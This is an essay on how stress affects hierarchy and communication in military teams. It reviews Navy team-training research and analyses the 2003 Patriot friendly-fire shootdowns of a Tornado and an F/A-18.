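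Many researchers believed that stress makes organizations more hierarchical. They thought leaders under pressure made more of the decisions themselves and listened less, while subordinates deferred to them more. Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, pointed out that the evidence came largely from studies of governments and large organizations, and from observations of airline crews. Junior pilots in those crews sometimes failed to give the captain information that would have prevented a crash. Some older studies of small groups had instead found that leaders asked for more opinions under stress.

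Driskell and Salas tested the two views on 78 male students at a Navy technical school. Each student sat alone in a room and met his partner over closed-circuit television. The partner was an actor on videotape. In half the conditions he was introduced as Lieutenant Webster, who outranked the student, and in the other half as Seaman Webster, whom the student outranked.

The pair then looked at 25 slides, each with two checkerboard patterns, and judged which pattern contained more white. The student made a first choice, saw his partner's choice and then made a final one. The researchers had picked slides on which people split about evenly, so there was no good visual reason to prefer either answer. They also arranged for the partner to disagree most of the time, and counted how often the student kept his own answer.

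To create stress, the researchers told some students to expect a little tear gas in the room during the task, though they never released any. The room had warning signs and exhaust vents, and the students knew tear gas from their training. The researchers also told these students that only their final answers would count for the team, so a failure would be theirs alone.

| Student's rank compared with his partner | Switched to the partner's answer, no stress | Switched to the partner's answer, under stress |
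|---|---|---|
| Junior | 43.0% | 58.9% |
| Senior | 26.7% | 40.5% |

Rank mattered a great deal, but stress made both junior and senior students more willing to give way to their partners. Under stress, juniors gave way in about 16 more of every 100 disagreements, and seniors in about 14 more. Senior students who feared tear gas were nearly as open to their partners' views as junior students who did not.

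Driskell and Salas reported F values, which compare the differences between groups with the variation within them. Dividing F by the sum of F and the error degrees of freedom gives partial eta squared, a measure of effect size. For stress, F was 18.35 with 73 error degrees of freedom, so partial eta squared is 18.35/91.35, or about 0.20. For rank it is about 0.26. Stress therefore accounted for about a fifth of the variation left after setting aside the other factors, a large effect for a psychology experiment.

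Stress did not detectably affect seniors and juniors differently (F = 0.073, p = .79). With only 78 people, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. But if leaders listened less under stress, as the belief goes, the seniors' figure should have fallen, and it rose by half.

The experiment is less helpful on whether subordinates speak up. The junior student made the final choice himself and the lieutenant's answer was only advice, so the student could give way but had nobody to persuade and no chance to stay silent. Driskell and Salas reasonably connect their result to pilots who hesitate to challenge a captain, but abandoning an answer is not quite the same as withholding it.

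### Loss of team perspective

A person can be willing to take advice and still be too absorbed in his own task to notice a colleague offering it. It is well established that stress narrows attention. Driskell, Salas and Johnston (1999) proposed in *Does Stress Lead To A Loss Of Team Perspective?* that it may also narrow team members' thinking from the team's work to their own part of it.

Their experiment supported this. People under stress had a weaker team perspective, and those with a weaker team perspective performed worse together. When the researchers controlled statistically for team perspective, the effect of stress on performance was much smaller. This is consistent with stress harming a team partly by making its members think as individuals. Statistical control can't prove that explanation, since something else, such as mental overload, might reduce both team perspective and performance.

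The 1999 result need not contradict the tear-gas experiment, because the tasks made different demands. The student with the checkerboards saw his partner's answer every time and had nothing else to do. In a CIC, someone has to realize that a colleague needs a piece of information and find a gap in the traffic on a net where that colleague is listening. If stress narrows attention, both become harder, even when everyone is willing to be corrected.

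### How much weight a leader gives each adviser

Driskell and Salas thought it was generally good that stressed seniors paid more attention to their partners, and doubted it would do harm in many real situations. The Vincennes is a reason to be less confident, since Captain Rogers fired partly because he listened to the reports that the aircraft was descending. The experiment could not show whether listening more led to better decisions, because the checkerboard slides had no clear right answer.

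Researchers at Michigan State University studied accuracy directly, using a computer simulation they had built for the Office of Naval Research. Hollenbeck, Sego and colleagues described it in *Team Interactive Decision Exercise for Teams Incorporating Distributed Expertise (TIDE2)* (1991). Each team member has different expertise and recommends a judgment, and the leader makes the decision. Because the researchers know the correct answer, they can measure how good each person's advice was and how well the leader used it.

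In *Multilevel Theory of Team Decision Making*, Hollenbeck, Ilgen and colleagues (1995) proposed that a team's accuracy depends mainly on three things. "Team informity" is how much of the relevant information the members have. "Staff validity" is how well their recommendations predict the right answer. "Hierarchical sensitivity" is how close the leader comes to giving each member's advice the weight it deserves.

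Giving every adviser equal weight can lead to worse decisions than listening only to the best one. Suppose one adviser is right 90 percent of the time and two others are each right 60 percent of the time, all independently. A leader who follows the majority will be right about 79 percent of the time. If one of the weaker advisers just repeats the other, the two always form the majority, and the leader will be right only 60 percent of the time.

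The two 1995 studies used 492 college students on a simulated command-and-control task. Their results differed in some respects, and Hollenbeck and colleagues discussed possible changes to the theory. *Extending the multilevel theory of team decision making* (Hollenbeck, Ilgen and colleagues, 1998) later reported strong support for it. In that test, 380 people worked in 95 four-person teams on a simulated naval task, and the factors in the theory together accounted for over half of the variation in the teams' accuracy. That figure does not separate the effect of the leader's weighting from the effects of the other factors.

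The 1998 study dealt with feedback and experience, both scarce at sea, rather than fear. A leader in a simulation can learn after every trial who was right and adjust, but a captain may watch dozens of unidentified aircraft turn away without ever learning what they were. He therefore has to judge his advisers by their confidence, rank or performance in exercises.

### Whether stressed leaders stop listening

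In the experiment that tested the common belief most directly, stressed seniors gave more weight to a junior's view. On this evidence, the belief is wrong about small teams, or at least badly stated. Other work suggests that stressed seniors may fail to notice what people are telling them, or give too much weight to the wrong person. Telling a captain to be more open-minded would do little about either problem.

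Driskell and Salas doubted that their result would hold in bigger groups. A leader with one partner has only one other source of information, but a leader with twenty people might cope with stress by relying on two or three he trusts and ignoring the rest. A cruiser's CIC is somewhere in between, with a small group around the captain and many more people speaking on the nets. Under stress, the captain could become more receptive to the officer beside him and less aware of everyone else, which would make both sides of the old argument partly right.

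The type of stress may matter too. A crew can remove the danger from an attacking aircraft by dealing with it correctly, but a student can't remove tear gas by judging checkerboards well. Driskell and Salas called for research on whether people respond differently in these two cases. Their students also had little to keep track of, whereas overload is central to Johnston's definition of stress.

Student experiments are best at showing that a particular cause can have a particular effect. The tear-gas study could isolate rank because the partner was a stranger who said the same things to everyone, which would not be possible in a real crew. But the students knew nothing about Webster except his rank. A sailor knows whether the lieutenant is competent, whether he punishes people for false alarms and whether he will still be in charge next month. The percentages in these studies therefore can't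 be applied to a crew with that much history.

In *Team Performance on Monitoring Tasks*, Hollenbeck, Ilgen and colleagues (1995) had 20 four-person teams work on a naval simulation in two three-hour sessions. The sessions were long enough to study flagging attention, but too short to study the trust or resentment that builds up over a deployment.

Later research has mostly studied related questions instead of repeating the tear-gas design. Matusik, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *The Highs and Lows of Hierarchy in Multiteam Systems*, argue that hierarchy both helps and hinders groups of teams that must work together. Bisbey and colleagues, writing in the *Journal of Expertise*, conclude that shared mental models tend to degrade under acute stress, even in teams made up entirely of experts. Modupe Akinola's *How do hormones related to stress and status attainment affect team performance*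 reports that groups whose members had high testosterone, a hormone linked to competing for status, made the best decisions only when their levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, were low. The researchers measured the hormones but did not change them, so the study shows only an association.

The later result most useful to a crew comes from Ellis's (2003) Michigan State dissertation, which found that stress made teams worse at getting information from the member who had it, but that this effect depended on how much information the team had shared before the stress began. Teams that shared more also had more accurate and more similar mental models. Criticizing the team as a whole, rather than one member, did not directly improve teamwork, but it reduced the harm stress did to passing information to the right person.

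## 1993 to the present: training crews to anticipate, challenge and debrief

Ellis's finding suggests that a crew's habits before a crisis affect how well it shares information during one. From about 1993, Navy researchers and their contractors tried to build those habits by teaching crew members to send information before anyone asked for it, understand their teammates' jobs, contradict a superior and review their own teamwork after an exercise. The training didn't require new consoles, but it took time from busy crews.

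### Sending information before anyone asks

An air-warfare coordinator can ask the identification supervisor for a contact's IFF reply, or the supervisor can volunteer it. Researchers call asking and answering "explicit coordination" and volunteering "implicit coordination". A volunteered report takes one message instead of two, and it arrives even if the coordinator forgets to ask. But the supervisor has to know what the coordinator needs and when, which requires a shared mental model.

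Alphatech, a contractor on the TADMUS program, believed that good crews volunteer more information as they get busier and that other crews could learn to do the same. It tested this in the Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training (TACT) experiment. Green (1994), a naval officer who had taken part as a student, analyzed the ratings in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*.

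Twelve five-person teams used the mock CIC, six at the Naval Postgraduate School in California and six at the Surface Warfare Officers School in Rhode Island. There was no captain, so the tactical action officer led each team. The participants were 59 officers and one civilian. *Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams* (Sperry, 1995), another thesis on the same trial, lists 17 of the 60 as having no time at sea.

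Each team ran a busy scenario and a quieter one before the training period, and two more after it. Four control teams received no coordination training. Four others learned to recognize signs of stress and adjust how they worked together, watched scripted videos of good and bad teamwork, and practiced in two extra scenarios. The last four had the same training, plus a prompt every three minutes for the leader to tell the crew how he saw the situation.

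Observers scored the teams from 1 to 7. The table gives the averages, with the gains as Green reported them.

| Four teams in each group | Performance before | Performance after | Gain | Teamwork before | Teamwork after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.56 | 3.58 | 0.02 | 3.40 | 3.53 | 0.13 |
| Training | 3.56 | 4.28 | 0.72 | 3.54 | 4.26 | 0.73 |
| Training and leader's summaries | 4.69 | 5.52 | 0.83 | 4.56 | 5.42 | 0.86 |

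The first two rows are the best evidence that the training worked, because both groups started with the same performance score and only the trained teams improved much. The extra practice might explain part of the gain, but the control teams barely improved over their own four scenarios, so practice alone probably did little.

Green calculated a probability of 0.011 of seeing performance differences this large if the training had no effect. That figure is too low because he counted each team's two later scenarios as separate observations, which turned 12 teams into 24 data points even though the same five people produced each pair. Entin and Serfaty, in *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999), also reported that the training improved performance compared with the control group, but they were describing the same experiment.

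Another concern is that each site had its own pair of observers, and the pair in Rhode Island gave the teams with leader's summaries much higher scores than the others even before the training. Green recommended reviewing how the contractor chose and trained its observers.

### What a leader's summary does to disagreement

The effect of the summaries is harder to judge. Teams whose leaders gave summaries finished with the highest scores, but they had started more than a point ahead and gained only 0.11 points more than the teams trained without summaries. Green did not test whether that difference could be due to chance.

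The summaries were meant to let crew members report only what differed from the leader's description of the situation. This keeps the net clear, but it also means that silence counts as agreement, even from someone who had no chance to speak. If a leader on the Vincennes had given such a summary, he would have told everyone that the contact was an F-14.

Green warned that operators must learn to speak out when they disagree, because one of them may hold a critical fact that the leader lacks. He had reason to worry. According to Sperry, an earlier Alphatech experiment found that telling a team its leader's current assessment reduced explicit coordination and increased errors. If the leader includes the evidence in a summary, such as "possible fighter, based on one military reply", the crew at least knows what would change the leader's mind.

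### Whether the training helped most under stress

Serfaty (1996), in *Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training*, claims that the training improved performance "especially in conditions of high stress". Green found no significant difference between the busy and quiet scenarios. This result does not directly contradict Serfaty's claim, because Green tested whether stress changed the scores overall, not whether it changed the effect of training.

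His graphs don't support Serfaty's claim. Teams with the basic training gained more in the quiet scenarios than in the busy ones, and teams whose leaders gave summaries gained about equally in both.

The scenarios may not have separated high stress from low stress very well. The busy ones had more contacts and more ambiguity, but Green thought that a single aircraft that did not answer could frighten a crew as much as a crowded screen. He also doubted that any laboratory could reproduce the stress of a real encounter.

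### Counting offers and requests

Researchers measure whether a crew anticipates its members' needs by comparing how much information people volunteer with how much they have to request. A person's anticipation ratio is the number of unprompted messages they receive divided by the number of requests they make. In Sperry's example, a crew member receives 3.3 unprompted messages a minute and makes 2.1 requests, for a ratio of 1.57. A ratio above 1 suggests that teammates are anticipating what the person needs.

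An observer can collect the data with tally marks. The two psychologists who did so in the TACT experiment agreed on about 85 percent of their coding after about 16 hours of practice. But the tally does not record whether a message was true. Suppose a captain receives 12 unprompted reports and makes six requests, a ratio of 2. If one operator then volunteers a false altitude six times, the captain has received 18 reports and the ratio rises to 3. The Vincennes's tactical information coordinator, who took "every open spot" on the net, would have raised his crew's ratio in the same way.

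Sperry compared the four best-performing teams of the 12 with the three weakest. The best had a ratio of 1.97 and the weakest 1.65, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.099).

Leaders of the best teams asked for information 0.505 times a minute, while leaders of the weakest asked 0.228 times. Both volunteered it at almost the same rate, 0.495 and 0.494. The ratio of information volunteered to information requested was therefore about 0.98 for leaders of the best teams and 2.17 for leaders of the weakest, which makes the worse leaders look better. Subordinates in both groups volunteered information to their leaders at about the same rate, so the good leaders' extra requests were not due to crews telling them less. Sperry's explanation was that the good leaders knew which further questions to ask, such as whether a contact's altitude or IFF code fitted the rest of the picture.

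The best teams also acknowledged more messages, 2.1 a minute compared with 1.3. Sperry suggested that weak leaders' silence led their subordinates to repeat themselves. A plain "roger" is not full closed-loop communication, but the sender knows from it that someone was listening.

The ratio also fell in the scenarios where the theory predicts a rise. In the busy scenarios it went from 2.09 in the first period to 1.45 in the last, although the theory says that people under pressure should volunteer more and ask less. They did volunteer more, but their requests increased faster. In the quiet scenarios the ratio rose from 1.67 to 2.29.

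These results come from seven teams, and Sperry tested more than 50 measures of communication. At the usual threshold of 5 percent, two or three of every 50 tests will appear significant by chance. The leaders' questions should be studied in a new experiment, but they already show why a crew should not train simply to raise its ratio, since a captain who asks "Which track, and who read it?" lowers the ratio but may prevent a mistake.

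### Learning a teammate's job

Cross-training teaches crew members enough about each other's work to know what a teammate needs. They can hear an explanation of a teammate's job, watch someone do it or take a turn at it. On an Aegis ship, an officer who had worked the identification supervisor's control box would know that its range gate didn't follow the hooked track. If someone reported a military reply, he might ask where the gate was pointing.

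In *The Impact of Cross-Training on Team Functioning* (1996), Volpe, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues tested cross-training on 80 male undergraduates working in pairs. They divided the students among four conditions, with or without cross-training and with a heavy or light workload. Cross-trained pairs showed better teamwork, communication and performance. The researchers had expected the benefit to depend on workload but found no evidence that it did.

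Two people can exchange jobs more easily than a CIC crew can. An electronic-warfare supervisor needs long training, so a few hours at his console won't qualify anyone to replace him. But that time may be enough to teach the air-warfare coordinator what the console can't show, which is probably more useful for judging an unidentified aircraft than learning to operate it. An experiment with undergraduates can't establish how much of this training a Navy crew would need.

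Cross-training can also help crew members take over work from an overloaded colleague. But knowing each other's jobs makes matters worse if two people each assume that the other is watching a contact's altitude. On the TACT observers' form, helpers received low marks if they neglected their own duties or took over a task without telling anyone.

### Practice in contradicting a superior

An operator may know that a report is wrong and still keep quiet. The TACT questionnaire asked participants whether checking the leader for mistakes tended to reduce his authority, and whether pointing out an error during a mission was a bad idea. Someone who answers yes to both is unlikely to provide backup to an officer who needs it.

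Assertiveness training is meant to change what juniors do in that situation. Trainees learn to state a concern, give the evidence, suggest an action and persist if nobody answers. In *Training Team Performance-Related Assertiveness* (1996), Smith-Jentsch, Salas and Baker compared ways of teaching assertiveness. Lectures and demonstrations improved trainees' attitudes toward speaking up, but trainees behaved more assertively only after practice and feedback.

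It isn't enough for a captain to announce that he welcomes correction. His crew may believe him and agree with him but still not know what to say on a crowded voice net with ten seconds left.

A crew might practice with an exchange like this invented one. An unidentified aircraft is 20 miles from a cruiser. Someone on the shared net says, "He's coming down, nine thousand." A second person answers, "Descending, nine thousand, aye," which only acknowledges the report but sounds like another observation. The air tracker, whose readout shows 9,600 feet and rising, says, "That doesn't look right," and nobody replies. The air-warfare coordinator tells the captain that the aircraft is descending.

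In the better version, the air tracker says, "Air-warfare coordinator, air tracker. I dispute the descent on track 3062. My console shows 9,600 feet and climbing, up from 8,900 three miles ago." The coordinator repeats, "Track 3062, 9,600 and climbing on your console," and the tracker says, "Correct." The coordinator then tells the identification supervisor to hook the same track and read its altitude twice. "Track 3062, 9,700," says the supervisor, and a few seconds later, "9,800, climbing." The coordinator asks, "Who has it descending, and on what track number?"

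The tracker's first report was also true, but it gave his colleagues nothing to check. In his second, he names the listener, the aircraft, the source of the figure and the trend. The coordinator's last question is needed because whoever reported the descent may have hooked a different aircraft. Checking a second console can catch that mistake or a misread number, but not an error in the computer's track.

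The whole check might take 20 seconds. An aircraft flying at 360 knots covers two nautical miles in that time, so a crew has to check only the reports that could determine whether the captain fires.

### Debriefing against a model of teamwork

In guided team self-correction, an instructor asks questions after an exercise and crew members identify their own mistakes. They organize the discussion around a model of good teamwork and finish by agreeing on what to change next time. In other debriefs, the instructor often goes through events in order and tells the crew what it did wrong.

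The Navy's version, Team Dimensional Training, divides teamwork into four parts. "Information exchange" covers using the available sources and passing on what others need. "Communication delivery" covers giving complete, brief and clear reports. "Supporting behavior" is another name for backup, and "initiative and leadership" means giving guidance and setting priorities.

This arrangement can reveal a habit that a chronological debriefing would miss. Suppose a crew leaves out the track number when reporting a helicopter, an airliner and a patrol boat in one exercise. An instructor working through the timeline may treat these as three small slips, or pass over them because none caused harm. Under "communication delivery", the crew would see the same mistake three times. A recording can also show that the crew reported an aircraft's altitude wrongly, even if nobody learns what the aircraft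 was.

In *Guided Team Self-Correction* (2008), Smith-Jentsch, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues compared the method with debriefings that went through events in order and gave team members a smaller role. Across two studies, the teams that used the model developed a more accurate understanding of teamwork, worked together better and achieved better results. Because the debriefings differed in both how the discussion was organized and who did the talking, the comparison cannot show which change mattered more.

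### From Navy schools to infantry squads

By the mid-1990s the researchers had promising methods, but Serfaty noted that naval command crews still lacked systematic team training. Budget and personnel cuts made such training harder to provide, and the Navy increasingly wanted crews to train aboard ship. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, in *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, describe an attempt to put the TADMUS lessons on a personal computer for use in Navy schools and on ships.

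The program had separate modules on stress, teamwork and decisions. One story had two versions. In the first, an officer in the CIC loses data from other ships and yells at his crew, who start yelling at each other. In the second, he relaxes his neck muscles, tells himself he can handle the problem, and finds out the data link's radio frequency has changed. He plans to raise it in a debriefing.

Each student worked through the lessons alone. McCarthy and colleagues wanted the computer to teach the basic ideas so that instructors could concentrate on group exercises. They considered feedback and guided self-correction essential to those exercises. This division of labor was sensible, but a short-handed ship might install the software and skip the exercises. Their paper describes the design but gives no results from crews that used it.

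The Army later adapted the Navy's debriefing method for infantry squads treating casualties under fire. *A Team Training Field Research Study* (Johnston, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) compared four squads that had three and a half days of classroom, computer and live training with four that had one day of live exercises. The setting, a mock village with actors, simulated explosions and fake blood, was much closer to the real job than that of most team experiments. An earlier version of the program had involved two Marine squads.

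The trained squads performed 55 percent of the expected casualty-care actions in one live scenario and 78 percent in the next, while the comparison squads performed 40 and 38 percent. Trained squads also showed more of the desired behavior in debriefings, 80 percent against 38 after the first of these scenarios and 88 against 45 after the second. The two groups did not differ in how united or effective the soldiers felt, or in how they rated the atmosphere of the debriefings. Crews' own ratings of their teamwork may therefore miss real differences in how they work together.

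The debriefing scores partly reflect what the trained squads had been told to do. One item on the observers' checklist was whether the discussion followed the four teamwork dimensions, which the standard Army debriefing does not use. The casualty-care results don't have that problem, but Johnston and colleagues could not assign squads at random, and one trained squad missed the last scenario, leaving three trained squads to compare with the four others. The trained squads had also practiced in a computer model of the same village and completed an extra live scenario there. The training as a whole may well have helped, but nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the debriefings.

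### Pooled results, and how long the gains last

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, make it less likely that these methods only appeared to work because of chance results in a few trials. Keiser and Arthur combined 61 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (2021) and found an average improvement of 0.79 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average participant who had a debriefing would do better than about 79 percent of those who did not. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli had found an improvement of 0.67 standard deviations across 46 samples in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013).

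McEwan and colleagues (2017), in *The Effectiveness of Teamwork Training on Teamwork Behaviors and Team Performance*, looked at team training more broadly and found moderate benefits on average. Lectures alone did not reliably improve teamwork, which fits the earlier result on assertiveness. Salas and colleagues (2008), in *Does Team Training Improve Team Performance?*, combined 45 studies and also found moderate benefits, which varied with the content of the training, team size and how stable the membership was.

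Salas, Nichols and Driskell compared three of the Navy's methods in *Testing Three Team Training Strategies in Intact Teams* (2007). Coordination and adaptation training, which includes TACT, showed the clearest benefit, and cross-training contributed little. The comparison drew on few studies, so it is weak evidence against cross-training, but it gives crews with little training time a reason to put coordination first.

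An average across classrooms, hospitals and military simulators doesn't show how much a particular crew will improve or whether the improvement will last. The TACT teams ran their final scenarios right after the training, and the infantry squads finished theirs within the same few days. A ship may not meet a dangerous aircraft until five months into a deployment, and neither trial measured what people remembered after that long.

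Evidence from combat is scarcer still. Johnston and colleagues cite an earlier Army program in casualty response that measurably reduced deaths from wounds. The program included commander-led debriefings, but it also taught medical skills, which may account for most of the lives saved. Researchers can't easily run a similar comparison for air defense, because crews rarely fire at aircraft and mistaken shootdowns are even rarer.

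Turnover can undo the training even if nobody forgets it. If a third of a crew leaves each year, about 44 percent of the pairs who trained together will still be intact after 12 months. The remaining members may expect a newcomer to volunteer information that he doesn't know they need. Common phrases and a common debriefing model should survive turnover better than familiarity with a particular colleague, since a school can teach them to everyone.

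New members may also help a crew. *Team coordination dynamics*, a study of three-person teams operating a simulated drone, found that teams with a new mix of members adapted better to unexpected obstacles than teams that had stayed together. People who have worked together for a long time may settle into a routine and stop checking one another. But the experiment tested how teams get around an obstacle, and a newcomer to a CIC may also have to contradict an officer he has just met.

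## 2003: two Patriot shootdowns and the crews behind them

Most of the Navy's training assumed that a crew had enough people for someone to notice a mistake and object. The U.S. Army's Patriot missile batteries had far smaller crews when American and British forces invaded Iraq in March 2003. At 2:48 a.m. Kuwait time on 23 March (22 March in Greenwich time, the date most accounts use), a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing its pilot and navigator. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a U.S. Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq. Both times, the soldiers thought an enemy missile was coming because their computer displayed one.

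### A descending Tornado and one minute to decide

The Tornado, serial number ZG710, was the second of a pair flying back to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait. The lead aircraft reached the base, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank. ZG710 had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet when the missile hit it.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions, coming straight at the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide. It sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired in self-defense.

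The computer had chosen that symbol by comparing the aircraft's flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending toward Ali Al Salem fitted them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

In its summary, the ministry does not name the people in the van, normally an officer and an assistant, or report what they said to each other.

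### What the battery could check

The crew had little outside help because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, which had voice and data links. Without its own data link, the crew could not see how other units had identified nearby aircraft.

McCarthy (2013) concluded in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, that the battery was left with one source of identification, the encrypted form of IFF called Mode IV. The battery's Mode IV equipment was working, but the Tornado's was not, probably because of a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The ground crew had checked it before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, so neither airman had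 reason to think it had failed.

All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used Mode I, an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the Mode I codes. The board suspected that the battery's poor connection to the battalion had made the codes harder to get. If so, part of the communication failure happened before the Tornado appeared on the screen.

The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but having them would have helped only if the Tornado could still answer in Mode I. If the power failure had disabled the aircraft's whole IFF system, the Patriot crew's second query would also have gone unanswered, which might have made them more confident that they were looking at a missile.

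The crew could have asked the neighboring battery to find out from the battalion whether a friendly aircraft was descending toward the base. If each spoken message took ten seconds, the four messages needed to relay the question and the answer would have left 20 seconds of the minute for someone at the battalion to find the track. This might have worked, but only if one of the crew had thought of it immediately. A data link would probably have been more useful than a better radio, because the crew might have seen a friendly aircraft on the screen before the computer changed its symbol.

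The board thought a wider picture would probably have helped the crew recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. It also found that waiting would likely have been enough, since the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to recognize false alarms. An American Patriot platoon leader quoted by CAPSS complained that simulated air battles had so much happening at once that "all it trains you to do is just react."

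Waiting would also have been dangerous if the missile had been real, because it would have been aimed at the battery's own radar. U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators found no negligence and that nobody was disciplined. The rules therefore allowed a crew with almost no outside information to fire because of one symbol and one unanswered query.

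### Two batteries and a battalion agree

White's F/A-18 was one of two returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk just after midnight on 2 April. The Patriot crews near Karbala were better connected than the crew in Kuwait, but in this case the connections made the mistake more convincing.

According to Central Command's summary of its investigation, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's control center, which designated it a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also detected what appeared to be a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile."

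Some of the men on the Vincennes who reported a descent had probably only heard about it from others. The second battery near Karbala had its own radar, so its report did not merely repeat the first. But Patriot radars use the same kind of equipment and software, so whatever misled one could have misled the other. The control center received reports from both batteries but did not know whether they were wrong for the same reason.

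Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, gives more detail. Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had been embedded with the battalion but left before the shootdown, so his account relies on unnamed sources. They told him that the second battery, Echo, saw a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact point on its own position. His account warrants some caution because his Army sources also said the Tornado had appeared on the screen as a cruise missile, which conflicts with the board of inquiry's findings.

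Riggs saw stronger evidence himself before the invasion. The battalion's screens kept showing missiles that did not exist, and sometimes showed friendly aircraft as missiles. Once, soldiers in the operations center were watching what seemed to be a ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, which made Patriot, threw open the door and yelled, "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

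The soldiers tried to learn to tell false missile tracks from real ones. This may have hurt them on 2 April, because the symbol for White's aircraft reportedly looked unlike any false track they had seen, which would have made it more believable as a real missile.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders added a human check. Hawley (2017) reports in *Patriot Wars* that batteries kept their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The computer could select a target but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who studied both shootdowns for the Army, thinks commanders wanted a second look at each target before the system engaged it.

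The check was flawed because a soldier would normally think of readying a launcher as preparation, but if the computer had already decided to engage, it removed the last obstacle to firing. The battalion's tactical director, the officer in charge of its control center, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, he wanted only to prepare for a possible engagement. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The tactical director either did not know which mode they were in or forgot under pressure.

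In Hawley's account, the result clearly differed from the order, but other accounts give the order in different words.

| Account | What the control center ordered | What the center apparently wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley | Bring the launchers "to ready" | To prepare, but not yet fire |
| Riggs's unnamed sources | Bring Echo's launchers "up to operate" | Unclear |
| The Washington Post's paraphrase of Central Command's summary | Launch two missiles | To fire |

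NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* gives a fourth version. It is an unofficial rewrite of a news story, so its wording may not be reliable. It quotes Central Command as saying that the center ordered the battery "to launch status" and that soldiers violated the procedures for doing so. It also quotes a statement that the center's staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests that they did intend to fire.

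Hawley's account is the most plausible of these. Riggs's sources and the quotation in NBC News Clone also describe an order to change the launchers' status, which the Post may have shortened to an order to launch. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement once the missiles were in the air. That criticism makes more sense if he had not meant to fire. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted, and a Central Command spokeswoman told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

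A recording might have settled what the director said, but Riggs reports that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working. Investigators had to rely heavily on what people remembered, as with the Vincennes's internal nets.

Closed-loop communication in its simplest form would not have caught this mistake. If someone in the battery had repeated "launchers to ready", the tactical director would have confirmed it, and the missiles would have fired anyway. The useful reply would have been something like, "We're in automatic. If I bring them up, they'll shoot." To say that, a soldier in the van would have had to realize that the director meant the order as preparation. The standby procedure was at most ten days old, so the battalion and its batteries had had little time to develop a shared mental model of it.

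### The batteries that held their fire

About 100 miles south of Echo, Alpha Battery was tracking White's wingman in the other F/A-18. According to Riggs's sources, the symbol for this aircraft suddenly changed from an unknown target to a ballistic missile. Alpha received orders to launch, but its officers waited, examined the flight data more closely, and did not fire.

The next day, Echo's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the battalion and was allowed to fire on its own authority, but its officers no longer trusted the system enough to do so. Riggs's sources believed the 15 tracks were friendly aircraft too.

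Alpha's officers delayed an order from above until they had checked the evidence for it, an example of what the Navy calls "forceful backup". They may have been no better trained or more willing to disagree than Echo's officers. Alpha was farther to the rear and had more time, while the soldiers at Echo thought a missile was about to land on them. Neither Riggs nor Hawley says how many seconds Echo had.

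The soldiers at Echo could have opened a display called "track amplification data", which would have shown whether the target was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. The missiles launched before anyone looked at it. Like the altitude on the Vincennes, the speed was available at the console, but a soldier had to call it up.

Whether the displayed speed would have saved White depends on what the radar was tracking. In Central Command's account, the crews mistook his aircraft for a missile, so the display should have shown an aircraft's speed. Hawley believes that electromagnetic interference created a false track, and that the interceptor flew toward a missile that was not there, switched on its seeker and found the F/A-18 nearby. A false track could have had a false speed, and the display might then have confirmed the soldiers' mistake.

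Some evidence favors the first explanation. Alpha's officers apparently saw reason for doubt in the flight data for the second F/A-18, and the Army board believed the tactical director had enough information to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley attributed the board's conclusion to hindsight bias. He was right that evidence looks clearer afterward, but he did not explain what the board thought the director should have noticed.

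### Two mistakes in 11 engagements

Patriot units made 11 engagements during the campaign, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called this 18 percent rate of fratricide unacceptable. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) counts all nine missile engagements as successes. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, was confident about eight and judged the ninth a probable success.

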